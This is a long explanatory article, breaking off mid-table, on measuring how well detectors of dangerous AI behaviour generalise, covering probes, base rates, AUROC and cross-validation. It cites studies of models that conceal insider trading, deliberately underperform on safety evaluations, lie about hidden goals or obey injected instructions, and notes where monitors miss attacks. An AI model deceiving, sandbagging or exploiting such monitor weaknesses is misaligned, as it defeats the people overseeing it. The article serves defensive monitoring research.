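# Estimating how well a learned detector of dangerous AI behaviour will work in new deployments

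## What does it mean for a detector of dangerous AI behaviour to generalise?

A detector of dangerous AI behaviour is a classifier, a program that takes a record of what an AI system has read, computed or written and returns a number. The number is high when the record resembles the dangerous examples developers trained it on. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, run detectors to keep customers from getting help with cyberattacks or weapons. Researchers are building others to detect dangerous behaviour by the model itself, such as lying to a user, sabotaging a task or deliberately doing badly on a test. Both kinds have to work on material that nobody had collected when they were trained.

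A detector generalises when it stays accurate on examples outside its training data. The same detector may do well on new transcripts from the source of its training data but badly on its first week of real traffic, so a claim that it generalises is incomplete until someone specifies the new data.

### The detectors and their targets

The activation probe is the cheapest detector to run. To produce each piece of its answer, a language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that developers fit to those numbers. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's own. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and estimates that they cost less than a ten-thousandth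 as much to run as a language model doing the same job.

A fine-tuned text classifier is a language model, usually a fairly small one, that developers train further on labelled conversations until it outputs a score for harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic in which a probe screens all traffic and only suspicious exchanges go on to a second stage, which combines a probe with a fine-tuned classifier.

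Learned detectors are usually compared with a prompted language model, which needs no labelled examples. Someone writes an instruction describing what to look for, adds the text to be checked and takes the model's answer as the verdict. Kramár and colleagues regard such models as inherently more robust to unfamiliar inputs because they are so general. However, the smallest model they tried, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, missed 11% of attacks in short prompts and 55% of attacks in very long ones.

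How well a detector generalises depends at least as much on what it detects as on how it is built. Some detectors look for dangerous user requests, such as a request for malware. An expert can read and label these requests, and attackers supply real examples. Much the same is true of prompt injection, where an attacker plants an instruction in a document or web page for an AI agent to find.

Other detectors look for what the model does. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested probes on a model that concealed insider trading and deliberately underperformed in safety evaluations. The correct label for such behaviour can depend on facts that appear nowhere in the text. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared two specially trained models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. Only one of them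 is lying, but the transcripts have the same structure. They therefore trained probes on falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the same transcript, which anyone can label, and tested whether the probes also caught falsehoods that no reader could identify from the transcript.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field still lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. If they are right, some of a deception detector's measured errors may be errors in the labels, which is mostly not a problem for detectors of malicious requests. Some detectors fall between these two kinds. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studied probes that activate just after an agent has taken in an injected instruction and predict whether the agent will carry it out. The attack comes from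 outside, but the label records what the model did.

### Scores, thresholds and rare events

A detector returns a number called a score, and an operator sets a threshold above which a score raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more dangerous cases but also flags more harmless ones, so the choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. When Kramár and colleagues set thresholds, they gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate on attacks, because attacks are rare.

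The counts below are for a hypothetical detector with one fixed threshold. The top row is a test set with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless transcripts, and the bottom row is a deployment in which one transcript in 10,000 is dangerous.

| | Dangerous, flagged | Dangerous, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set (2,000 transcripts) | 950 | 50 | 10 | 990 | 99.0% |
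| Deployment (1,000,000 transcripts) | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 989,901 | 0.94% |

The detection rate, the share of dangerous transcripts that the detector flags, is 95% in both the test (950 of 1,000) and the deployment (95 of 100). The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless transcripts that it flags, is 1% in both. But precision, the share of alerts that are right, is much lower in the deployment. There the detector raises 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so a reviewer would work through about 106 alerts for each real case. The detector is as good as it was in the test. Precision falls because the base rate, the share of all transcripts that are dangerous, is lower in the deployment.

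With base rate π, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the relation is

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

When π is tiny, the term with f dominates. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He assumed a million log records a day, of which 20 belonged to intrusions. Even a system that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting the detection rate to 70% would lower that share only to 58%, so improving detection helps little while false alarms remain common.

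The formula also shows that for at least half of all alerts to be right, the ratio d/f must be at least as high as the odds against a case being dangerous. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns tools for predicting violent crime, puts the required ratio at 99 for a base rate of 1%. For the deployment in the table, the required ratio is 9,999, and the invented detector's ratio is 95. To meet the requirement with no loss of detection, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

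Deployed systems have moved partly in that direction. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier version of Anthropic's misuse detectors, reports that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% for the newer system on production traffic, or 500 alerts per million exchanges. If 100 of the million exchanges were dangerous and the system caught them all, one alert in five would be correct.

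The base rate is often a guess. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting unethical actions before they happen, reports precision at an assumed rate of 8%. It takes this figure from a rate of malicious user queries, as the closest available proxy for misbehaviour by models, and states that the two differ. The detector in the table would have a precision of 89% at that rate, but a precision figure is hard to interpret without its base rate.

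Researchers often summarise a detector without choosing a threshold at all, by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random dangerous example scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of the dangerous example and S⁻ that of the harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The measure does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it averages over all pairs, and an operator cares mainly about the highest-scoring harmless cases. Suppose 5% of harmless transcripts score above every dangerous one, and the dangerous ones score above all the rest. The AUROC is 0.95. At any threshold that keeps false alarms below 5%, the detector catches nothing.

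Real detectors come close to this. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. One of Gao's probes for injected instructions had an AUROC of 0.922 but, at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had obeyed the attacker. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance, and so treats the result as too weak to support a general claim. Still, one example is enough to show that a high AUROC does not guarantee any particular detection rate.

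A false-alarm rate also needs a unit, such as a check or a task. An agent may trigger many checks during one task, but the reviewer spends time on tasks. Gao calculates that if each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a harmless task contains ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in the task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

### Training error, population error, deployment error

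Each of these measures can be calculated for the same detector on different data, and much confusion about generalisation comes from mixing up the data. The apparent error is the error on the training examples. The population error is the average error over all the examples that the same source could have produced. The deployment error is the error on the data the detector receives in a particular product, with its own users, model and period of use. Only the deployment error matters to an operator, and it is usually the hardest of the three to measure.

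Apparent error can be a useless guide to population error. A program that stores every training transcript with its label makes no mistakes on the training data, but may do no better than chance on new transcripts. Fitting a real detector lowers its apparent error in the same way, though less extremely. Testing the detector on other examples from the same source avoids this problem, assuming the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.).

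Examples are identically distributed if they all come from the same population, so that the mix of topics, lengths and dangers does not change from the first example to the last. They are independent if, once the population is known, learning how one example turned out does not help predict another. Ten attempts by an agent at the same task are not independent, because anything about the task that confuses the detector affects all ten.

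Some statistical guarantees need only a weaker condition, exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable when every reordering of it is equally probable. Independent and identically distributed examples are always exchangeable, as *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) points out, but exchangeable examples are not always independent. For example, a developer might pick one prompt template at random and generate 1,000 transcripts from it. The transcripts are exchangeable because every ordering of them is equally probable, but they are far from independent because they share a template. A test on them measures the detector's error for that one template, however many transcripts the developer adds.

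Gao wanted thresholds that would, with 95% confidence, keep the false alarm rate on future tasks below a set limit, and showed that exchangeable data cannot guarantee this unless the data are also independent. A 5% limit requires at least 59 independent harmless cases. One benchmark in the study had 23, too few even for a 10% limit, so Gao's procedure set no threshold for that benchmark.

Using population error to estimate deployment error requires the further assumption that the deployment draws its examples from the same population as the test. Gao calls this step transport. It can fail even within a single benchmark. Thresholds that Gao set for 10% false alarms on one part of the injection data produced between 18.7% and 20.0% on another. More test data from the old population can't fix this, because it only makes the estimate of population error more precise, and that error may differ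 from the deployment error.

### How a deployment can differ from the test

A distribution shift is a difference between the process that generates the test data and the process that generates the deployment data. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, notes that nobody can learn a classifier that is robust to such a shift without some assumption about how the two processes relate. The usual assumptions fix one part of the process and let another vary. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) gives the common classification, whose main categories are covariate shift, label shift and concept shift.

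Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same. Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each part of a text, using only short prompts. It missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of attacks inside very long prompts, although a prompt's length doesn't change whether it contains an attack. The false alarm rate can also change. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a detector, flagged 0.3% of ordinary harmless coding prompts and 14% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. If a security firm became a large customer, the false alarm rate would rise even though the definition of an attack stayed the same.

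In label shift, the base rate changes, but dangerous examples still look like earlier dangerous examples and harmless ones like earlier harmless ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) considers a future where developers have a few confirmed cases of misbehaviour and thousands of harmless transcripts, but its test set is half dangerous and half harmless. This is fine for the paper's purposes because AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate have the same expected value whatever the mix. Precision changes with the mix, as the table of counts shows, and so does overall accuracy.

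In concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied identical denials from a model without a hidden goal and a model with one. The denial is honest from the first model and a lie from the second, so a detector that works from the text alone faces concept shift when it is moved from the first to the second. A probe might still tell them apart, because the two models' activations can differ even when their words do not. A company also causes concept shift when it forbids a kind of request it used to allow.

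*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest of these changes, because it comes from something the learning procedure has no access to. Operators can often spot new inputs in unlabelled traffic, for example when prompts get longer or an unfamiliar language appears. But when concept shift changes only the labels and not the inputs, the detector's scores stay the same, and the operator will not find out until someone labels new examples.

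## What do a held-out test set and cross-validation estimate?

This section assumes that a deployment draws its examples from the same population as the labelled data. The developer has a limited number of labelled examples and needs them both to train the detector and to measure its error. A single split uses each example for either training or testing, while cross-validation uses every example for both, in different rounds. The two methods differ in precision and in which detector's error they estimate.

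### A single split, and what small counts can show

The developer shuffles the examples, sets aside perhaps a fifth of them as a test set, trains the detector on the rest and runs it on the test set. Each test example i has an error eᵢ, which is 1 if the detector's verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average of these errors is the estimated error rate. Averaging over only the dangerous test examples gives the miss rate, and averaging over only the harmless ones gives the false-alarm rate.

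No test example influenced the training, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average across test sets. Its likely error depends on how many examples it is computed from. Suppose a detector catches 57 of 60 dangerous test transcripts, a detection rate of 95%. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 60), or 2.8 percentage points. The usual textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 89.5% to 100.5%, even though a detection rate cannot exceed 100%.

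The exact binomial interval does better. For 57 caught out of 60, it runs from 86.1% to 99.0%, so the detector may miss anywhere from one dangerous transcript in a hundred to one in seven. If the true detection rate were 86.1%, the detector would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 57 or more of the 60. If the rate were 99.0%, it would have the same chance of catching 57 or fewer. The Wilson interval, an approximation, runs from 86.3% to 98.3%. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, used it for proportions in their experiments because it is more accurate than two standard errors either way. With ten times the data, 570 caught out of 600, the exact interval would narrow to about 93% to 97%.

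A low false-alarm rate takes far more examples to establish. If the true rate is f, the probability that n independent harmless examples raise no alarm is (1 − f)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 0.1%, a developer needs enough examples to bring this probability down to 5% at f = 0.001, which takes 2,995 harmless examples with no alarms. The same formula gives Gao's minimum of 59 harmless cases for a limit of 5%. If one example does raise an alarm, the number needed for the 0.1% limit rises from about 3,000 to about 4,700. The hypothetical detector needed a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,500 for half its alerts to be right. Demonstrating that rate would take about 31,500 harmless examples with no alarms.

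Developers can often collect thousands of harmless transcripts, but not thousands of dangerous ones. If they have 100 confirmed cases of sabotage and hold out one fifth for testing, the test set contains only 20. Catching 19 of them gives an exact 95% confidence interval for the detection rate of 75% to 99.9%. Those 20 cases are also unavailable for training. The result depends on which 20 cases were randomly selected, so developers may be tempted to report a favourable split, as Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*.

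### Cross-validation step by step

In k-fold cross-validation the developer shuffles the n examples and deals them into k equal parts, called folds. With ten folds, the developer trains a detector on folds 2 to 10 and tests it on fold 1, then trains a new detector from scratch on all folds except fold 2 and tests it on fold 2, and so on. After ten rounds every example has one error, from a detector that did not train on it. The estimate is the average of all n errors:

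CV error = (1/n) Σⱼ Σ_{i in fold j} ℓ(f₋ⱼ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f₋ⱼ is the detector trained without fold j, xᵢ is an example, yᵢ its label, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. All 100 cases of sabotage now count towards the detection rate, and each detector trains on about 90 of them. The price is k training runs. That is trivial for a probe but may be expensive for a fine-tuned language model.

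When dangerous examples are rare, some random folds may contain none. If 20 of 2,000 transcripts are dangerous and the developer splits them randomly into ten equal folds, each fold will contain two dangerous transcripts on average, but the probability that at least one fold contains none is about 78%. A detection rate can't be calculated for such a fold, and the detector tested on it has trained on all 20 dangerous transcripts instead of an average of 18. Stratified folds prevent this. The developer shuffles the dangerous and harmless transcripts separately and divides each group evenly among the folds, so that every fold receives 2 dangerous and 198 harmless transcripts. The detection rate within a fold can still only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so it is better to count the catches over all folds. That estimate is still based on only 20 dangerous examples.

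Cross-validation is also slightly pessimistic. A developer who has finished cross-validating normally trains a final detector on all n examples, whereas each tested detector trained on only (k − 1)/k of them. More data usually makes a detector better, so the estimate tends to be too high, as the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains. The size of the effect depends on how much the detector still gains from more data. For ordinary least squares, the simplest method of fitting a weighted sum of features to a numerical label, there is an exact formula when the features and the noise follow normal distributions. With noise variance σ² and p features, the average squared error after training on n examples is

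σ² + σ²p / (n − p − 1).

With 20 features and 100 examples, this is 1.253σ². Ten-fold cross-validation trains on 90 examples, so it estimates 1.290σ² on average, which is about 3% too high. Five-fold cross-validation trains on 80, and its estimate is about 7% too high on average. With 10,000 examples, the excess is negligible for either number of folds. Using more folds reduces the excess, which is smallest in leave-one-out cross-validation, where each fold is a single example.

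### The detector in hand and the average detector

The estimate is pessimistic because each tested detector trains on fewer than n examples, and using more folds mostly removes this bias. Even if every tested detector had trained on n examples, there would still be two different errors to estimate, which Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) distinguish in *Cross-validation*. Err_XY is the error, on new data from the same population, of the model fitted to the developer's actual training set. Err is the average of Err_XY over all the training sets of the same size that could be drawn from that population. An operator about to deploy a detector wants to know Err_XY, whereas a researcher comparing training methods in general wants to know Err.

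Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary least squares, cross-validation estimates Err better than it estimates Err_XY, even though it uses the developer's own data. They assumed that the true relation between features and label is linear, with independent, normally distributed noise of constant variance. Under these assumptions, once the features of the training examples are fixed, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of Err_XY, so it contains no information about whether this particular training set produced a better or worse model than usual.

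For least-squares regression with normal noise, the true error of a fitted model is independent of its cross-validation estimate. The true error depends on the training labels only through the fitted weights, while the estimate depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the labels and the values fitted on the full data. Suppose we add to every label a fixed weighted sum of that example's features. Each least-squares fit, whether on all the data or on k − 1 folds, changes its weights by exactly the amounts added, so every held-out prediction moves by as much as its label and the held-out errors stay the same. The fitted values are themselves such a weighted sum, so subtracting them from the labels leaves the residuals without changing the estimate. By a classical result, the fitted weights and the residuals are independent under normal noise, and therefore so are the true error and its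 estimate.

If two developers each fit and cross-validate a model on the same inputs, but with independent noise in their labels, the first has no reason to prefer her own cross-validation result to the second's as an estimate of her model's error. In a simulation with 100 examples and 20 features, Bates and colleagues found a correlation of less than 1% between the cross-validation estimate and the true error of the fitted model.

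How much this distinction matters depends on how widely models trained on different training sets vary in quality. If the number of features is fixed, that variation shrinks faster than the sampling error of the estimate as the data grow, and the distinction soon stops mattering. It persists if the number of features grows along with the data, because the variation and the sampling error then shrink at the same rate. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) adds that the gap can be substantial for flexible methods such as random forests (averages of many decision trees) when there are many features.

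The theorem doesn't cover most probes, although a probe may have thousands of activation values as its features and only a few hundred dangerous examples, which seems to match the unfavourable case. The theorem applies to a numerical label and a fit without regularisation, the penalty on large weights that developers commonly add to prevent overfitting. Bates and colleagues also simulated logistic regression, the standard way to fit a weighted sum to a yes-or-no label, and found a small correlation, though a larger one than for least squares. With a strong penalty on a least-squares fit, the correlation rose to as much as 15%. Cross-validation therefore probably gives a little information about a particular probe.

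A single split avoids the problem if the developer deploys the same detector they tested. The estimate then concerns that detector specifically, and because the test examples are fresh, ordinary confidence intervals are valid as long as there are enough examples. But developers often retrain on all the data after the test, because leaving out a fifth of the dangerous examples seems wasteful. The retrained detector is untested, and the result for least squares applies again, so the split estimates the average error better than the error of the detector in use. The interval also becomes slightly too narrow, although Bates and colleagues consider this effect too small to worry about in practice. A developer can therefore get a figure for one specific detector only by keeping the test examples out of its training permanently.

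### Why the usual interval is too narrow

Most people who report an interval with a cross-validation result treat the n errors as if they came from n independent tests. They compute the standard deviation s of the errors, take s/√n as the standard error, and extend the interval 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean error for 95% confidence, or 1.645 for 90%.

The errors are not independent, even when the examples are. Two errors in the same fold come from the same detector, and if that detector is a poor one, both are more likely. Two examples in different folds have each helped to train the detector tested on the other. Write a₁ for the variance of one error, a₂ for the covariance of two errors in the same fold and a₃ for the covariance of two errors in different folds. The variance of the average is then

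[a₁ + (n/k − 1)a₂ + (n − n/k)a₃] / n,

and the usual interval keeps only a₁. Both covariances are typically positive, so it leaves out something that makes the estimate less certain.

Tiny covariances add up because there are so many pairs. In one simulation, Bates and colleagues fitted a penalised logistic regression to 90 examples with 1,000 features, of which only four mattered. The intervals were meant to miss the true error only 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. An average correlation of about 0.02 between pairs of errors is enough to produce that factor.

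Some developers use a cruder interval, based on the k fold averages instead of the n separate errors. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) tried it with five folds on about 1,800 ordinary tabular datasets, measuring AUROC. The nominal 95% intervals contained the reference value only about 55% of the time. Part of the shortfall comes from the multiplier 1.96, which is too small for five values. It would have reduced coverage to about 88% even if the folds had been independent, with no shared training data. Replacing it with the correct one raised the coverage to 70%. The reference values were themselves estimated from held-out data, which probably accounts for some of the remaining misses.

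No clever formula applied to the same n errors can fully repair the interval. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004, as Bates and colleagues recount, that a single run of cross-validation admits no unbiased estimate of its own variance. More training runs are necessary, and Bates and colleagues propose a scheme they call nested cross-validation. (The same name usually refers to a way of choosing a detector's settings, which is a different procedure.) Their scheme measures directly how far cross-validation estimates fall from the truth:

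1. Deal the data into k folds and set one fold aside.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the other k − 1 folds, which gives an estimated error.
3. Train one model on all k − 1 folds and test it on the fold set aside. Square the difference between this test error and the estimate from step 2, and call the result A.
4. Part of A arises only because the fold set aside is small. Estimate that part as the variance of the errors in the fold divided by the number of examples in it, and call it B.
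5. Repeat for each fold and for many random deals. The average of A minus the average of B estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation.

The subtraction works because the fold set aside is independent of everything else, so its noise only adds to the squared difference. Suppose the inner cross-validation gives an error of 12% and a fold of 100 examples gives 15%. Then A is 0.03², or 0.0009, and B is about 0.0013. The difference is negative, which a squared error cannot be. A single round therefore can't give a usable estimate, and Bates and colleagues needed about 200 random splits of the data into folds for stable results. The square root of the final figure, after a small adjustment for sample size, replaces the usual standard error. They also correct the error estimate for the smaller training sets.

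The table gives the share of nominal 90% intervals that missed the true error of the particular trained model. An ideal method would miss 10% of the time. The single split used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, and the final model was refit on all the data.

| Data | Usual cross-validation interval | Nested scheme | Single split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 100 examples, 20 features | 18% | 8% | 13% |
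| Simulated, 90 examples, 1,000 correlated features | 30% | 13% | 19% |
| Radar images of crops, 50 examples | 14% | 8% | 35% |
| Radar images of crops, 100 examples | 12% | 9% | 19% |

The nested scheme came closest to the target in every row, and its intervals were wider than the usual ones. The single split did worst on the crop data because its test set had only ten of the 50 examples. A model with a true error of 10.6% gets all ten right about a third of the time, and the interval then ends at about 6.6%, below the true error.

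Nested cross-validation requires about 1,000 times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation. Bates and colleagues report that it took ten seconds on a personal computer for their logistic regression, so a developer could easily run it for a probe on stored activations. Fine-tuning a language model that many times would take far too much compute.

### When the usual interval is valid

Bayle and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about almost the same interval. For right-or-wrong errors with a cross-validated error rate R, their 95% interval is

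R ± 1.96 √(R(1 − R)/n).

Bates and colleagues note that this interval is very slightly narrower than the usual one, which failed in their simulations. Yet Bayle and colleagues proved that the narrower interval's coverage converges to exactly 95% as n grows.

The two results are compatible because they concern different targets and different conditions. Bayle and colleagues aim to cover the k-fold test error, which is the average true error of the k detectors trained during cross-validation, rather than the error of the final detector. Cross-validation tests those k detectors, so its result follows their error more closely. In the least-squares simulation of Bates and colleagues, the cross-validation estimate had a correlation of 8.5% with the k-fold test error and less than 1% with the error of the final model. However, developers deploy the final detector rather than the k detectors, so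 they have to assume that it is about as good.

The proof also needs independent and identically distributed examples and a stable training method. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) describes a method as stable when small changes to the training data leave its output nearly unchanged. Bayle and colleagues require a weaker property, loss stability, which concerns how much the loss on a new example changes when one training example is replaced, after subtracting any change in the average loss. The mean square of this difference must shrink faster than σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the expected loss from one example to another. With a fixed number of folds, an even weaker condition is enough. *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (2025) emphasises that the detectors need not resemble each other internally. Only their losses count, so two probes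 with quite different weights meet the condition if they make the same mistakes.

Bayle and colleagues tested their intervals on particle-physics and flight-delay data, with training sets of 700 to 11,000 examples. Coverage was close to 95% even at 700. The learning algorithms used settings chosen for stability, such as strong penalties and shallow decision trees, but the intervals also held up for less stable versions of the same algorithms. A broader benchmark of 13 interval methods by Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues also found that Bayle and colleagues' method performs very well. Some other intervals have guarantees for any finite sample, but the narrowest one that Bayle and colleagues computed was 91 times as wide as the widest of their own.

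The failures that Bates and colleagues found mostly involve about 100 examples or fewer, or many features per example, where stability is doubtful and a limit theorem may be a poor guide. It is easy to overstate the relevant sample size for a detector of dangerous behaviour, because the detection rate is averaged over dangerous examples only. If 90 of 5,000 transcripts are dangerous, the estimate of the detection rate is closer to the simulation with 90 examples than to the experiments with 700. The false-alarm rate is estimated from the other 4,910 transcripts, and the usual interval is probably adequate for it.

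Comparing two detectors is harder than assessing one. The natural approach applies the same formula to the difference between their losses on each example. That difference usually varies less than either loss, so σ² is smaller and the stability condition is harder to meet. When Bayle and colleagues made their methods less stable, the comparisons too often indicated that one method was better, although the intervals for single methods were still good. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) gives a conservative alternative for two methods that are each stable separately. It uses a 97.5% interval for each error, from L₁ to U₁ and from L₂ to U₂. In large samples, the difference then lies between L₁ − U₂ and U₁ − L₂ with at least 95% confidence. This interval can be much wider than necessary because it ignores that the two estimates tend to rise and fall together.

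### An estimate for one particular detector

Pan and colleagues address the operator's question with an "honest" estimator. It estimates the true error of the detector that the developer will recommend for use, which was trained on one particular training set. The test set from the same split gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of that error. Pan and colleagues improve this estimate by using results from other random splits of the same data, about 40 in their experiments.

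They assume that the detectors from all these splits are comparable, in the sense that their true errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². The simpler of their two versions then takes a weighted average:

estimate = (E₀/σ₀² + μ/τ²) / (1/σ₀² + 1/τ²),

where E₀ is the test error of the chosen detector, σ₀ is the standard error of that test, and the other splits supply estimates of μ and τ². Suppose the chosen detector has a miss rate of 10% on its own test set, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The average over all splits is 6%, and the true rates vary between splits with a standard deviation of 2 points. The combined estimate is 6.8%. It lies nearer the average because the detector's own test is noisy and the detectors do not differ much. If they differed more, or if the test set were larger, the estimate would move towards 10%.

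In simulations, the method was about as accurate as the better of the single split and cross-validation, and sometimes slightly more accurate than both. When Pan and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 80 training and 220 test examples, the typical error of the estimate fell by about 6%. The method's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 96% of the time on the bicycle data, 89% to 95% in simulations with a numerical outcome, and 85% to 93% in simulations where the measure was AUROC. The AUROC result is useful because most of the theory above concerns averages over single examples, whereas AUROC is an average over pairs.

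Like everything else in this section, the method assumes independent and identically distributed examples. It also treats each test result as approximately normally distributed around the true error, which requires a moderately large test set. With 57 of 60 dangerous examples caught, that approximation put the upper end of the interval above 100%.

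## How much does reusing data inflate measured accuracy, and how is the excess removed?

Cross-validation scores each test example with a detector that wasn't trained on it. Statisticians have also tested detectors on their own training examples, which makes the measured error too low, and then estimated how much to add back. This works for simple detectors but can fail badly for a probe that fits its training data perfectly. Measured accuracy is similarly inflated when a developer trains many detectors and reports the best one, or repeatedly uses the same test set.

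### Optimism and the perfect fit

The optimism of a detector is its error on new examples from the same population minus its apparent error:

optimism = Err_XY − err,

where Err_XY is again the true error of the detector in hand and err is its apparent error. The optimism of one particular detector is hard to estimate, so the usual methods estimate the average over training sets.

For least-squares regression with normal features and noise, the average apparent error is σ²(1 − p/n), where σ² is the noise variance, p is the number of features and n is the number of examples. With 20 features and 100 examples, the average apparent error is 0.8σ² and the average error on new data is 1.253σ². The difference, called the optimism, is 0.453σ², more than a third of the true error. As the number of features approaches the number of examples, the apparent error goes to zero.

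Most activation probes are past that point. Suppose a probe reads 4,096 activation values and the developer has 300 labelled transcripts. A perfect fit needs weights w for which w·xᵢ = yᵢ for every transcript i, which gives 300 equations in 4,096 unknowns. Unless one transcript's activations are an exact weighted sum of the others', such weights exist for any set of labels, even random ones. The apparent error is then zero whether or not the activations contain any information about danger.

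Training accuracy can still be inflated when there are more examples than weights. A classifier only has to get the sign of its output right, so with 8,192 transcripts in general position, twice the number of weights, it can perfectly fit exactly half of all possible labellings. Penalising large weights usually reduces the inflation, but the size of the reduction can't be calculated from the training data.

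### The optimism-corrected bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the optimism by simulating the whole process, treating the original data as the population and random samples from them as training sets.

1. Train the detector on all n examples and compute its apparent error.
2. Draw n examples at random from the data, with replacement. Some examples appear several times in this resample and others not at all.
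3. Train a new detector on the resample in the same way. Compute its error on the resample and its error on the original n examples.
4. Subtract the error on the resample from the error on the original data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, average the differences, and add the average to the apparent error.

With B resamples, and f_b for the detector trained on resample b, the corrected error is

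err + (1/B) Σ_b [error of f_b on the original data − error of f_b on resample b].

If the apparent error is 4%, and the refitted detectors average 3% error on their resamples and 9% on the original data, the estimated optimism is 9 − 3 = 6 percentage points and the corrected error is 4 + 6 = 10%.

Step 3 is the weak point because the refitted detector is tested on the original data, most of which it has already trained on. One random draw from n examples misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/n, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. This is 0.358 for 20 examples and 0.366 for 100, and it approaches 1/e, or 0.368, as n grows. The refitted detector has therefore trained on about 63.2% of its test examples, on average.

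Suppose a detector always fits its training data perfectly. When trained on a resample, it makes errors only on the 36.8% of the original data that the resample left out. If its error rate on those examples is E₁, the estimated optimism is 0.368E₁. The apparent error is zero, so the corrected error is also 0.368E₁. A probe that gets 20% of unseen transcripts wrong would therefore have a corrected error of only 7.4%.

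Efron and Tibshirani (1997), in *Improvements on Cross-Validation*, measured this shortfall with a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new example the label of the closest training example and so has zero apparent error. They generated labels at random, independently of the features, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. The optimism-corrected bootstrap estimated the error at 17.2% on average with 14 training examples and 18.0% with 20, compared with the roughly 18% predicted by the formula above.

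### The .632 and .632+ estimates

One remedy is to score each example only with detectors whose resamples left it out. The average of these scores is E₁, the leave-one-out bootstrap error. No detector is tested on examples it trained on, but E₁ understates accuracy because each detector has trained on only 63.2% of the distinct examples. Efron and Tibshirani report that E₁ agrees closely with cross-validation that trains on half the data.

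So err is too low and E₁ is too high. In 1983 Efron proposed a fixed compromise:

.632 estimate = 0.368 err + 0.632 E₁.

For the nearest-neighbour classifier on balanced random labels, err is 0 and E₁ is 0.5, so the estimate is 0.316. That is better than 0.18 but still far from the true error of 0.5, because the fixed weights count the apparent error too heavily when it carries no information.

The .632+ estimate moves the weight towards E₁ when the detector overfits. It needs a yardstick for how bad overfitting could be, and for this Efron and Tibshirani use the no-information error rate γ, the error the detector would have if labels and inputs were unrelated. Pairing every label with every verdict gives

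γ = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q,

where p is the share of examples labelled dangerous and q is the share the detector flags. The relative overfitting rate R, the weight w and the final estimate are

R = (E₁ − err) / (γ − err),

w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368R),

.632+ estimate = (1 − w) err + w E₁.

If E₁ equals err, R is 0 and the result is the .632 estimate. If E₁ equals γ, as it does for random labels, R and w are both 1 and the result is E₁, which is 50%. The table adds two invented probes. In both cases, half the examples are dangerous and the probe flags half of all examples, so γ is 50%.

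| Detector | Apparent error | E₁ | .632 | .632+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
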